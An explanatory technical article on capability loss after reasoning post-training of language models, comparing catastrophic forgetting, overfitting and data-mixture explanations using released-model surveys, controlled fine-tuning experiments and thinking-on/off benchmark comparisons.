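# Catastrophic forgetting, overfitting and data mixture as explanations for capability loss after reasoning post-training

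## Three explanations for a lost skill and what each predicts

Developers first train a language model to continue text, which is called pretraining. Shorter later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into an assistant, and often train it to write out long reasoning before it answers. Post-training raises scores in mathematics and programming, but fairly often lowers scores on other skills, such as obeying a formatting instruction, recalling a fact or answering briefly. Researchers offer three explanations, which call for different remedies. The new training may have destroyed or buried a skill the model had (catastrophic forgetting). It may have fitted the model too closely to the new examples (overfitting). Or the loss may come from what the training data contained and in what proportions (the data mixture).

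NVIDIA's mathematics model *OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B-nemo* shows the pattern. Its model card reports 67.8% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, against 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the general assistant that Meta made from the same pretrained model. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested both models on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. The pretrained model had 54.5% of the items right beyond chance. The assistant lost 10.8 of those 54.5 points, and the mathematics model lost 28.8. The mathematics model did worse even on multiple-choice mathematics items, where its corrected score was 15.0%, compared with 30.5% for the pretrained model.

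A model that beats its sibling by 16 points on competition problems has probably not lost the ability to do algebra. When Harmon and colleagues read individual outputs from narrowly trained reasoning models, they found one that, when the options were numbers, gave the number instead of the letter, although the prompt called for a last line such as "Answer: B". Their wording leaves it unclear whether this was OpenMath2 or a model trained on code. Other code models similarly put the answer inside Python code. Any of the three explanations could account for such behavior.

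### From base model to reasoning model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but treats a question as text to continue, so testers usually put a few solved examples in the prompt. Training on requests paired with good responses produces an instruct model, which needs only the request. A reasoning model is further trained to write a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens of working, before its answer. Some developers start this reasoning training from an instruct model. Others start from the base model, in which case the reasoning and instruct models are trained separately from the same base.

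Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one of the two main methods used to train a model after pretraining. The developer supplies complete responses and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

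In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a checker or grader scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the frozen copy's, averaged over answers the new model writes. According to *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025), recent reasoning pipelines often shrink or drop this penalty to encourage exploration, which may make forgetting worse.

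Here, capability loss means a lower score after post-training on a skill the comparison model shows, whatever the cause. The score may be accuracy on a single attempt or pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Either score can fall even if the model keeps the skill. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first reported a 3.0-point deficit on commonsense questions, present in all twelve of its fine-tuned variants. The paper withdrew that finding because the deficit became a 1.7-point gain when the prompt for the same 300 questions asked for only the answer letter. The deficit had appeared only when the models reasoned at length, so some losses may come from reasoning before answering rather than from the training. Asking for only the letter does not suit every task, however. On logic questions, it lowered the base model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the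 33% expected from guessing.

Answer format can inflate gains as well. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a model's MATH score rose by about 35 points. The share of responses that put the final answer in a box, the convention for that benchmark, rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers barely changed (91.1% to 92.6%). By the paper's calculation, the increase in boxing accounts for 95% of the gain. Nobody regraded the unboxed answers, though, and some may have been wrong regardless of format.

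### Catastrophic forgetting

The term "catastrophic forgetting" goes back to experiments that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the best known of them. A small neural network learned the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, then trained on the 17 that involve a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

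The loss is abrupt because the network uses the same weights for every sum. Training on the ones sums sets the weights to values that give correct answers for those sums. Training on the twos then changes the weights to fit the twos, and nothing in the procedure keeps the answers to the ones correct. When McCloskey and Cohen presented all the sums in random order, a network of this kind learned both sets. The sets were therefore compatible, and the loss came from teaching them in sequence.

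In language models, forgetting likewise means losing a skill the model had because of later training on other data. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much wider definition that covers any systematic drift that harms a model's abilities, default behavior or reliability in carrying out instructions. There is good reason to look beyond a model's abilities, since an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on legal data held steady in factual knowledge (+0.4%) and on an instruction-following benchmark (+0.7%) yet dropped 16.4% in multilingual robustness. The paper's division between what a model can do, what it does by default and how it executes a request is useful for describing a loss. But its definition of forgetting is too broad, because it includes harmful drift from any cause, even overfitting, so any loss the other explanations might account for would already count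 as forgetting.

Large pretrained models have some protection against forgetting. French reports that networks first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain stopped showing catastrophic interference on later items from it, and Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting in most of the pipelines they examined. But in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025), the small model Flan-T5-Base still collapsed when trained on mathematics alone, falling from 81% to below 40% on a language-inference test within 1,000 steps and ending at 16.5%. The paper interprets the rapid drop as a shift in the model's internal representations. The final score hints at a shallower problem, because guessing among the two or three labels these tests usually offer would score a third or more. A model at 16.5% has quite possibly stopped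 giving labels at all.

Lost knowledge may have been erased, or it may still be stored but no longer reached. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, repeated the addition experiment and then retrained the network. Its score on the old sums had fallen to 12.5%, but rose to 86.3% after three passes and 97.5% after five. Fast relearning is weak evidence of stored knowledge when the material is easy, so they compared the old sums with sums involving a three, which were new to the network and no harder. Old and new sums improved at a similar rate over the first five passes, but over 25 passes the network made significantly fewer errors on the old ones. This advantage, which psychologists call savings, showed that some trace of the old sums had survived. French adds that later work found deeper forgetting, so savings are not guaranteed.

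A drop in performance is now called spurious forgetting if the underlying knowledge is still stored and recoverable. A single accuracy measurement cannot identify it. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose recall of old facts collapsed and then partly returned while training continued on new facts alone.

### Overfitting

A model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that its results worsen on unseen examples of the same kind, called in-distribution examples. Examples that differ from the training data in a known way are called out-of-distribution. Researchers detect overfitting by measuring the loss on examples held out of training. When a model overfits, this validation loss falls for a time and then rises, while training loss keeps falling. Strictly, then, overfitting is a failure at the new task. It can explain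 the loss of an old skill only if the same close fit also damaged performance on other tasks.

Signs of overfitting can disagree even on the new task. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning runs in which perplexity on test solutions rose sharply while test accuracy stayed level. A plausible reason is that the model comes to put nearly all its probability on one way of writing a solution. It then assigns a very low probability to a correct solution that is worded differently, though its own version still ends in the right number. Memorization, meaning near-perfect prediction of the training examples, is therefore not automatically harmful. In these experiments, however, it came with weaker out-of-distribution performance and poorer robustness, and the overfitting explanation needs that link between memorization and harm.

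Papers also use "overfitting" to mean specialization to the training distribution or its format. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) asked why, after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, models lose the ability to learn other tasks from examples in the prompt. It gave trivia questions to a model tuned on a true-or-false task and counted how often the model replied "True" or "False". Because every training example has the same output format, every update pushes the model toward that format, whatever the input. Validation loss doesn't reveal the problem, because the held-out examples share the format and the habit helps on them. The number-for-letter habit looks like a case of this. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) uses the terms more cleanly, treating format specialization as a kind of forgetting that sets in early and may leave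 deeper knowledge intact, and keeping "overfitting" for cases where validation loss rises.

An even looser use of "overfitting" concerns benchmarks. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that developers bring benchmarks into the training distribution by collecting similar SFT data and building RL environments that serve as proxies for the test. A model tuned this way can score higher than its general skill warrants, even if it has memorized no test items. Benchmark tuning can also make a skill appear lost without removing it. If an instruct model practiced on prompts resembling an instruction-following test and the reasoning model did not, the gap between their scores will look like a decline.

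### Data mixture

A data mixture is the kinds of training data used in a stage and their proportions. In one form of the data-mixture explanation, the instruct and reasoning models started from a common base and learned different things, so the reasoning model never had the skill it seems to have lost. OpenMath2 fits this explanation closely. Harmon and colleagues list it among models trained from an instruct model, but NVIDIA states that it was trained from the Llama base model, had no instruction tuning on general data and might not answer well outside mathematics. The 54.5% starting score is also the base model's.

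Harmon and colleagues also tested the models under different conditions. They gave base models solved examples showing the answer format, but gave post-trained models a written instruction. OpenMath2 therefore had to follow a kind of instruction it had not been trained on, and the gap between it and Llama Instruct in following that instruction reflects a difference in training. If OpenMath2 also fails to produce facts that the base model could, forgetting could still explain those failures.

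Forgetting a skill is easily confused with never having learned it. In the Flan-T5 experiment, a model trained only on language inference did not gain mathematics. The paper counts this as one direction of a "bidirectional" forgetting, although the model had never learned mathematics and so could not have forgotten it.

The other form of the explanation is interference, in which two kinds of data conflict and learning one hinders learning the other, even when the model trains on both together. For example, a mixture might contain 1,000 multiple-choice prompts, 700 paired with a long reasoning trace and 300 with a bare letter, with nothing in the prompts to show which is wanted. SFT loss is lowest for a model that writes a trace 70% of the time and a bare letter 30%. That model will often write a trace for a user who wanted only the letter, and reordering the examples does not change which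 behavior minimizes the loss. A cue in the prompt, such as a setting that turns thinking on or off, removes the contradiction. A small model may also lack the capacity for both skills.

There is little direct evidence of interference. Thede and colleagues tuned models on mixtures that were half general data and still saw losses, and changing the data helped only some capabilities. These results are consistent with interference but don't rule out other causes.

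### What each explanation predicts

The most useful experiment for separating forgetting from overfitting used neither instructions nor reasoning traces. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on limited amounts of text from twelve domains. As training went on, loss on the training text went to zero, loss on unseen text from the same domain traced a U, and loss on pretraining text rose steadily. They measured forgetting at the bottom of the U, before overfitting set in, and it was already there. Their formula for the pretraining loss after fine-tuning is

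L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

where L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of unique fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining text mixed in. The other letters are constants fitted separately to each domain. For scientific papers β is 0.30, α is 0.74 and B is 544. Ten times as much unique data therefore doubles the middle term (10^0.30 ≈ 2), and a 1% share of pretraining text cuts it to about a quarter (6.44^0.74 ≈ 4).

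More unique data, the standard cure for overfitting, made forgetting worse, perhaps partly because a larger dataset allows more updates before the U-shaped curve turns upward. Mixing in earlier data, known as replay, nearly stopped the forgetting with little or no harm to performance on the new domain. When the share of earlier data was too high, loss on the new domain rose again, which the paper attributes to tension between the two kinds of text. The experiments used small models and measured loss, so they can suggest what to investigate in a reasoning model but can't predict how large the effects would be.

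The table below applies the same logic to all the explanations. Its predictions come partly from the definitions and partly from these experiments. In the table, "overfitting" means fitting the training examples. Format specialization behaves like forgetting in most rows, usually the kind that can be quickly reversed.

| Measurement or change | Forgetting predicts | Overfitting predicts | "Never taught" predicts | Conflict in the mixture predicts |
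|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls as usual | Falls toward zero | Falls as usual | Levels off higher than for either kind of data alone |
| Loss on unseen data of the same kind | May keep falling while the old skill declines | Falls, then rises | Falls as usual | Stays higher than for either kind alone |
| Old-skill score | High at the start, then drops | Drops mainly after unseen loss turns up | Low from the start | Low throughout, or rises only as the new skill falls |
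| More unique new data | Same loss or worse | Smaller loss | No change | No cure; worse if it crowds out the old data |
| A little replay | Prevents most of the loss | Helps only slightly | Nothing to replay; added data teaches a new skill | Helps one skill at the other's expense |
| Old and new data shuffled together | Loss largely disappears | Little change for the same number of passes | No change unless the data include the skill | Loss remains |
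| Brief retraining on the old skill | Fast return if hidden, slow if erased | Partial return; unseen loss stays high | As slow as first learning | Return, with a cost to the new skill |

An invented example shows how the three explanations differ. An instruct model scores 80% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that must be answered with a letter. A reasoning model from the same family, trained on mathematics traces, scores 70%. Chance alone could move such a comparison by two or three points, so the 10-point drop is real. Suppose three laboratories each find this drop and then take further measurements.

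| Further measurement (all figures invented) | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model and its score | Instruct, 80% | Instruct, 80% | Base, 69% |
| Final training loss | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Loss on unseen traces | 0.60 to 0.45, still falling | 0.60 to 0.50, then up to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.45, still falling |
| Letter score when unseen loss was lowest | 70% | 79% | 70% |
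| Letter score with five times as many unique traces | 67% | 79% | 70% |
| Letter score with 2% instruction data mixed in | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| Letter score after retraining on 100 letter-answer examples | 79% | 75% | 71% |

Laboratory A's result is a case of forgetting. The model had the skill and lost it while still improving on unseen mathematics, and extra traces made the loss worse. The 100 retraining examples brought the score back to 79%, whereas in laboratory C a model that had never learned the format gained one point from the same number. The difference between these gains, rather than the recovery alone, shows that the skill in A was hidden.

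B's model performed well until it began to overfit. The laboratory could have stopped training earlier or collected more traces, but replay would have helped little. C's reasoning model did not decline, since it started at 69% and finished at 70%. The 10-point gap comes from comparing it with a sibling model that had instruction training. If C had trained on instruction and reasoning data in one shuffled run, still got 70%, and found that the letter score rose only when mathematics accuracy fell, conflict within the mixture would be the better explanation.

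Real runs will seldom be this clear-cut, and one model can forget some facts, overfit its traces and lack a format all at once. The 10-point figure is also a net result, so a careful comparison has to track individual questions. For example, 150 questions could have gone from right to wrong while 50 went from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues call the wrong-to-right changes backward transfer.

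## Before-and-after comparisons of released models

Harmon and colleagues tracked individual questions in this way across almost 30 pairs of released models, each made up of a post-trained model and the checkpoint it started from. Both models in a pair answered the same questions from 12 public benchmarks. The researchers sorted the benchmarks' nearly 100 subjects into nine groups, such as logic, language and science. The final version of the paper, published at ICLR in 2026, adds six sets of mathematics problems with free-form answers. Every model answered each benchmark at least three times with different random seeds. Models could write up to 32,768 tokens, except for two Qwen mathematics models with a limit of 4,096.

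If a model answered a question correctly before training and wrongly afterward, it probably had the skill before training. This inference holds only if the earlier model was the actual starting checkpoint and its correct answer was not luck.

### Counting losses and gains separately

Average accuracy can stay the same after training even if the model forgets some answers, because it may learn others. A model that answers six of ten questions correctly before and after training scores 60% both times, but it may have lost two correct answers (forgetting) and gained two others (backward transfer). The distinction matters for knowledge questions, because learning one president's name does not make up for forgetting another's.

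OpenThinker3-7B is a reasoning model that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its overall multiple-choice score, corrected for guessing, barely changed from the starting model's, rising from 62.1% to 62.8%. However, 8.4% of all questions went from right to wrong, and 9.7% went from wrong to right. In the Knowledge group, it lost 5.6 points and gained 20.0, while in the Culture group it lost 16.4 and gained 4.0.

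Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. These percentages are shares of all questions, including those the model never knew, so the labels can make the loss sound milder than it is. OpenThinker3's forgetting rate of 8.4% counts as low, but it amounts to about 14% of what its starting model knew.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question may be right one day and wrong the next without having forgotten anything. To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. Every wrong answer is then a failed guess, and for every k − 1 failed guesses there should be one lucky one. If the accuracy is a, the share of questions the model got right by luck is therefore

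x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

An apparent loss due to chance needs a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer afterward. Treating the two as independent and multiplying their probabilities gives

F_chance = ((1 − a_pre) / (k − 1)) × (1 − a_post)

where a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after training. Adjusted forgetting is the raw share of right-to-wrong questions minus F_chance, or zero if the result is negative. The expected number of lucky gains comes out the same, so the researchers subtract an equal amount from backward transfer.

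If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no answers change from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10%. The share of lucky answers before training is 0.20 / 3 = 0.067, and multiplying it by the later error rate of 0.30 gives 0.02. Adjusted forgetting is 10% − 2% = 8%. The first version of the paper and the ICLR version both give about 6%, but the formula does not produce that figure.

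The correction is also too small in a common case. Under the same assumptions, a model that training has not changed, again with 80% accuracy on four-option questions, knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses on the other 26.7%. If it is run twice, a quarter of those guesses are right the first time, and three quarters of the correct guesses are wrong the second time, so 5% of all questions go from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 0.067 × 0.20, or 1.3%, which leaves 3.7% counted as forgetting when the true figure is zero. The correction is too small because it applies the overall error rate to questions the model guessed, and a model that had to guess once will probably have to guess again.

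In practice the leftover is probably smaller, because models tend to repeat the same answer to a question they can't solve. Harmon and colleagues suspect that RL training hardly changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, so its measured forgetting of 1.3% and backward transfer of 1.4% give a rough idea of the leftover's size. They also repeated part of the analysis using only questions on which two runs agreed, and saw the same overall trends. So differences of a point or two between models mean little, but guessing does not explain the larger losses.

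### Reasoning training from a base model

Some base models have both an instruct and a reasoning descendant, so the two can be compared directly. DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models in the table on reasoning traces from its larger model R1. All figures are percentages of the multiple-choice questions after the correction for guessing.

| Base model | Descendant | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Score before and after |
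|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 → 55.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 54.5 → 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 6.7 | 8.2 | 72.3 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 | 72.3 → 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.0 | 10.0 | 72.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.4 | 6.7 | 50.1 → 30.1 |
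| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.7 | 14.3 | 50.1 → 57.4 |

For the Llama model and the larger Qwen model, reasoning training caused slightly smaller losses and larger gains than ordinary instruction tuning. So, as measured by multiple-choice benchmarks, these reasoning models have no less knowledge than their instruct counterparts. The benchmarks leave out much of what users complain about, such as long-winded answers and ignored formatting requests.

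Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained with RL on mathematics, is the exception. It lost 21.4 points, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained from the same checkpoint, lost 8.7. Starting from that checkpoint therefore did not make such a large loss inevitable. Harmon and colleagues read the answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and attributed most of its loss to weak adherence to the prompt. The model also sometimes produced random text in several languages.

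The largest losses in most of these models are in the groups labeled Culture and Knowledge. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 29.0 points in Culture, and Llama 3.1 Instruct lost 25.3. The Culture losses are weak evidence that post-training erodes cultural knowledge, because the group contains only two small tests, one about sports and one about recommending films. The Knowledge group includes a test of counting objects. The researchers grouped tests partly because they showed similar trends, so the group names only loosely describe the tests.

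The gains also need careful interpretation. Base models often get a question wrong because of its format, and Harmon and colleagues conclude that much of the backward transfer reflects better instruction following. To see what reasoning training adds beyond that, they examined models that could already follow instructions.

### Reasoning training from an instruct model

Harmon and colleagues split these models by the amount of training data. The small-data group contains s1.1, in three sizes, and two versions of LIMO, all trained for a few passes over a small set of reasoning traces. Forgetting in s1.1 was 7.7% at 7 billion parameters, 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. It was 2.6% and 3.0% in the two LIMO models, which both have 32 billion parameters. The small-data models gained little outside mathematics, but s1.1-32B's score on free-form mathematics problems rose from 33.4% to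 64.3%, and the first LIMO model's score rose by about as much.

Repeated passes over a small dataset are a well-known cause of overfitting. If these models overfit their training traces, it did little damage to their other skills.

Results in the large-data group varied much more. OpenMath2 had the largest loss, but it started from a base model, so it does not belong in this group. Four of the other models, including one from the small-data group, all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which makes them the fairest comparison in the survey.

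| Model (7 billion parameters) | Training data | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Multiple-choice score | Free-form mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | Small set of traces | 7.7 | 9.1 | 62.1 → 63.5 | 28.9 → 37.6 |
| OpenThinker | Large, broad mixture | 12.6 | 7.7 | 62.0 → 55.1 | 28.9 → 43.3 |
| OpenThinker3 | Large, broad mixture | 8.4 | 9.7 | 62.1 → 62.8 | 28.9 → 66.0 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning | Large, mostly code | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 → 46.5 | 28.9 → 33.4 |

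The code-reasoning model forgot the most and gained the least. Its 14-billion-parameter version did little better, with 14.9% forgetting compared with 5.3% for s1.1 at the same size. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the broader training mixture protected the OpenThinker models. A mixture that covers many subjects trains the model somewhat on each, much as replay would.

The breadth of the training mixture plausibly explains some of the difference, but it cannot explain all of it. OpenThinker and OpenThinker3 were both trained on broad mixtures, yet they differ by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 5.1 points between OpenThinker and the code model.

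The amount of data doesn't explain forgetting any better. Harmon and colleagues associate small datasets with low forgetting, but three of their five small-data models have 32 billion parameters, and larger models generally forgot less. Most of the small-data advantage disappears among models of equal size. At 7 billion parameters, the small-data s1.1 forgot 7.7% and the large-data OpenThinker3 forgot 8.4%. At 32 billion, s1.1 forgot 3.9% and the large-data OpenThinker2 forgot only 2.9%. OpenThinker2 also more than doubled its score on free-form mathematics.

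### When the scorer cannot read the answer

The code-reasoning model's losses may come as much from the form of its answers as from their content. The benchmark software finds the final answer by matching a text pattern, so it misses numbers given in place of letters, and answers inside Python code that assigns the correct option to a variable and prints it. A person would give credit for such answers, but the survey counts them as forgetting. Harmon and colleagues themselves think weaker instruction following may be the main reason for the code models' poor results.

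Free-form problems offer a rough check, because they have no option letter to get wrong. OpenMath2, whose multiple-choice mathematics score had halved, scored 16.5% on free-form problems, compared with 3.7% for its base model. The 7-billion-parameter code model gained 15.8 points on free-form mathematics but also lost 11.4, whereas OpenThinker3 lost 1.7. Confusing numbers with letters cannot explain those losses, although answers buried in code still could.

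The wording of the prompt can also create false losses. Qwen2.5-Coder is a base model that Alibaba continued to pretrain on code. When Harmon and colleagues gave it bare instructions in a chat format, it seemed to have forgotten a great deal. For example, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might answer and then write code. When the prompt included a few solved examples to show the expected format, most of the apparent forgetting disappeared, and the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was 7.6%. The researchers call the difference "specious forgetting."

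To catch answers that pattern matching missed, they had another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read the end of each response together with the correct answer and judge whether the two agreed. This shrank some extreme results, especially those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, but did not change the trends. The check supports the survey's overall findings, but it gives less support for the code models' results because the side-by-side plots cover only models trained from a base model, which excludes the code-reasoning models. The per-model figures also did not change between the first version of the paper, which lacked this check, and the final one, so they probably still rest on pattern matching. The code models' 17.7% and 14.9% are therefore best read as upper estimates of lost knowledge.

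A model that replies with a number when the prompt asks for a letter has lost some of its ability to follow instructions, which causes problems for developers whose software expects a letter. A small amount of training on formatting may fix this, but a model that has lost the knowledge needed to answer needs a different remedy.

### Distance from the starting weights

Harmon and colleagues measured the change in a few models' weights relative to the size of the original weights, and the models that changed more forgot less. The ratio was 1.8% for OpenThinker, just over 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, while forgetting was 12.6%, 8.4% and 7.6% respectively. One might expect the opposite if training destroys old skills by overwriting weights. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they were trained on very different data, but they show that a model can change a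 great deal and keep most of its old skills. Which weights change, and in what direction, presumably matters more than the total size of the change.

Distance did seem to matter for merging, a cheap repair that averages the weights of two models:

θ_merged = α·θ_pre + (1 − α)·θ_post

Here θ_pre and θ_post are the weights before and after training, and α sets the share of the old model. Averaging is meant to keep the new skill and bring back the old ones. It did neither for OpenThinker3. A blend with α = 0.8, mostly the instruct model, lost 26.0 points relative to that instruct model on questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. It often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. Blends of Qwen2.5-Coder with its base model also did poorly.

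OpenThinker, whose weights had moved little, merged well. The blend with α = 0.8 scored 67.3% on the MMLU questions, compared with 66.1% for the instruct model and 60.0% for OpenThinker. It also kept most of OpenThinker's gain on the mathematics questions in that test (70.1%, against 65.3% before training and 72.1% after). At least for this model, the improvement in mathematics did not require the general losses. Even so, Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting, because only one of their three attempts succeeded, and only modestly. Thede and colleagues, who used a different merging method on models they had trained themselves, found that blends that forgot less had consistently learned less of the new task.

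### Comparing training methods under fixed settings

Thede and colleagues trained seven instruct models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. They trained every model for a single pass over the data with the same settings, whereas a survey of released models can't control each developer's training choices. They then tested the models with CapTrack, which adapts 28 existing benchmarks to measure abilities (such as knowledge, reasoning and working in other languages), default behavior (such as refusals, coverage and length of answers) and how well models carry out requests (such as following instructions, producing valid formats and using tools).

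They compared SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO measures this shift against a frozen copy of the starting model, which tends to keep the new model close to the original. SFT lowered scores by 12.66% on average, and DPO by 2.43%. These are relative changes, so a 12.66% drop would take a score of 80 to about 70.

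SFT and DPO used different datasets and learning rates in the main experiments, so Thede and colleagues repeated the DPO training with the number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size matched to SFT. The capability loss from DPO was still only 2.71%. They also tried GRPO, an RL method, on the medium-sized models with legal data. Its average loss was similar to DPO's, although some models lost more of their ability to carry out requests. By this measure, SFT is the most damaging of the three methods.

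The average conceals large differences between model families. The table gives relative changes after SFT on legal data.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

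Much of this looks like a model taking on the style of its new data. A legal publisher may want shorter, plainer answers, even though they usually cover less. Thede and colleagues accept that some of the changes they count are matters of preference. Other losses are harder to excuse, such as a fall of up to 29.4% in the Llama models' multilingual performance. Some losses were easy to reverse. Applying DPO after SFT reduced the Llama models' deficit in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%, which suggests that SFT had suppressed the skill rather than erased it.

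None of this training was designed to produce long reasoning, and the Llama models wrote 13.6% fewer reasoning steps after SFT. The ranking of methods may therefore not hold for models trained on long mathematical traces, which push models toward longer reasoning.

### Why released models cannot settle the cause

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between SFT and RL in their survey of released models, whereas RL caused less forgetting than SFT in the controlled experiments of *Retaining by Doing*. The survey could easily miss such an effect. Its RL models include both INTELLECT-2, which forgot 1.3%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which forgot 21.4%, and variation this large would obscure a moderate difference between the methods. It is also unclear which models belong in which group, since Harmon and colleagues describe OpenThinker3 as trained with SFT in one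 place and with RL in another.

Other comparisons have the same weakness. The code-reasoning model and OpenThinker3 started from the same checkpoint, but their developers separately chose the subjects, the number of examples, the source of the traces and the number of training passes. Any of these choices could have produced the gap in forgetting. Narrowly trained models also tend to give unreadable answers, so the apparent benefit of a broad mixture may partly come from answering in the expected format. Separating these influences requires experiments that change only the mixture.

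Harmon and colleagues write that for the large-data models "no single factor robustly explains the dynamics of forgetting and backward transfer," and they call the results preliminary. In an appendix to the final version, however, they name the composition of the training data as the main driver. Their evidence for this comes from regrouping the same models by one characteristic at a time without holding the others constant, so the more cautious statement is better supported.

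Comparing two endpoints also doesn't show what happened between them. A model that lost a skill in the first hundred steps and one that lost it only after overfitting would produce the same counts. The researchers acknowledge that the counts don't show whether knowledge was erased or is still stored but not retrieved.

The comparisons with base models on MMLU also used different prompts. The base models were given solved examples without reasoning and answered directly, while the post-trained models were told to think step by step. Some of the gains and losses on MMLU may therefore come from reasoning step by step rather than from the training.

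## Separating the effect of training from the effect of thinking

A reasoning model differs from its instruct counterpart in its weights and in what it writes before it answers, and either difference can lower its score. If a user asks for a product description without commas, an instruct model starts with the description. A reasoning model may first write 2,000 tokens of ordinary prose about the product, using commas as usual, and then use one in the description. The same weights might have produced a correct answer without the reasoning trace.

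To separate the effects of training and thinking, researchers keep the weights fixed and switch thinking on and off, which many recent models allow. If a model passes a test with thinking off but fails it with thinking on, the weights still hold the skill, and something about thinking caused the failure.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, measured how one model's answers changed as its reasoning trace grew longer. People who hear "some boys play" usually infer that not all of them do, although the sentence is logically true even if they all play. The researchers cut off the trace of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with a thinking switch, at various points and made it answer immediately. The model drew the everyday inference 35.8% of the time with no trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% by the end of the trace. The literal reading is also valid, but a benchmark that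 marked it wrong would show a drop of almost 35 points between no trace and the full trace, even though the weights were the same.

### Thinking on and off with the same weights

IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly 100 words or using no commas. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) ran it on five Qwen3 models and four Hunyuan models from Tencent, each with thinking on and off. The program checked only the final answer, not the thinking trace. A prompt passed only if the answer met every instruction in it. The table gives percentages of all prompts.

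| Model | Passed, thinking off | Passed, thinking on | Helped (fail to pass) | Hurt (pass to fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
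| Hunyuan-7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 70.98 | 72.46 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

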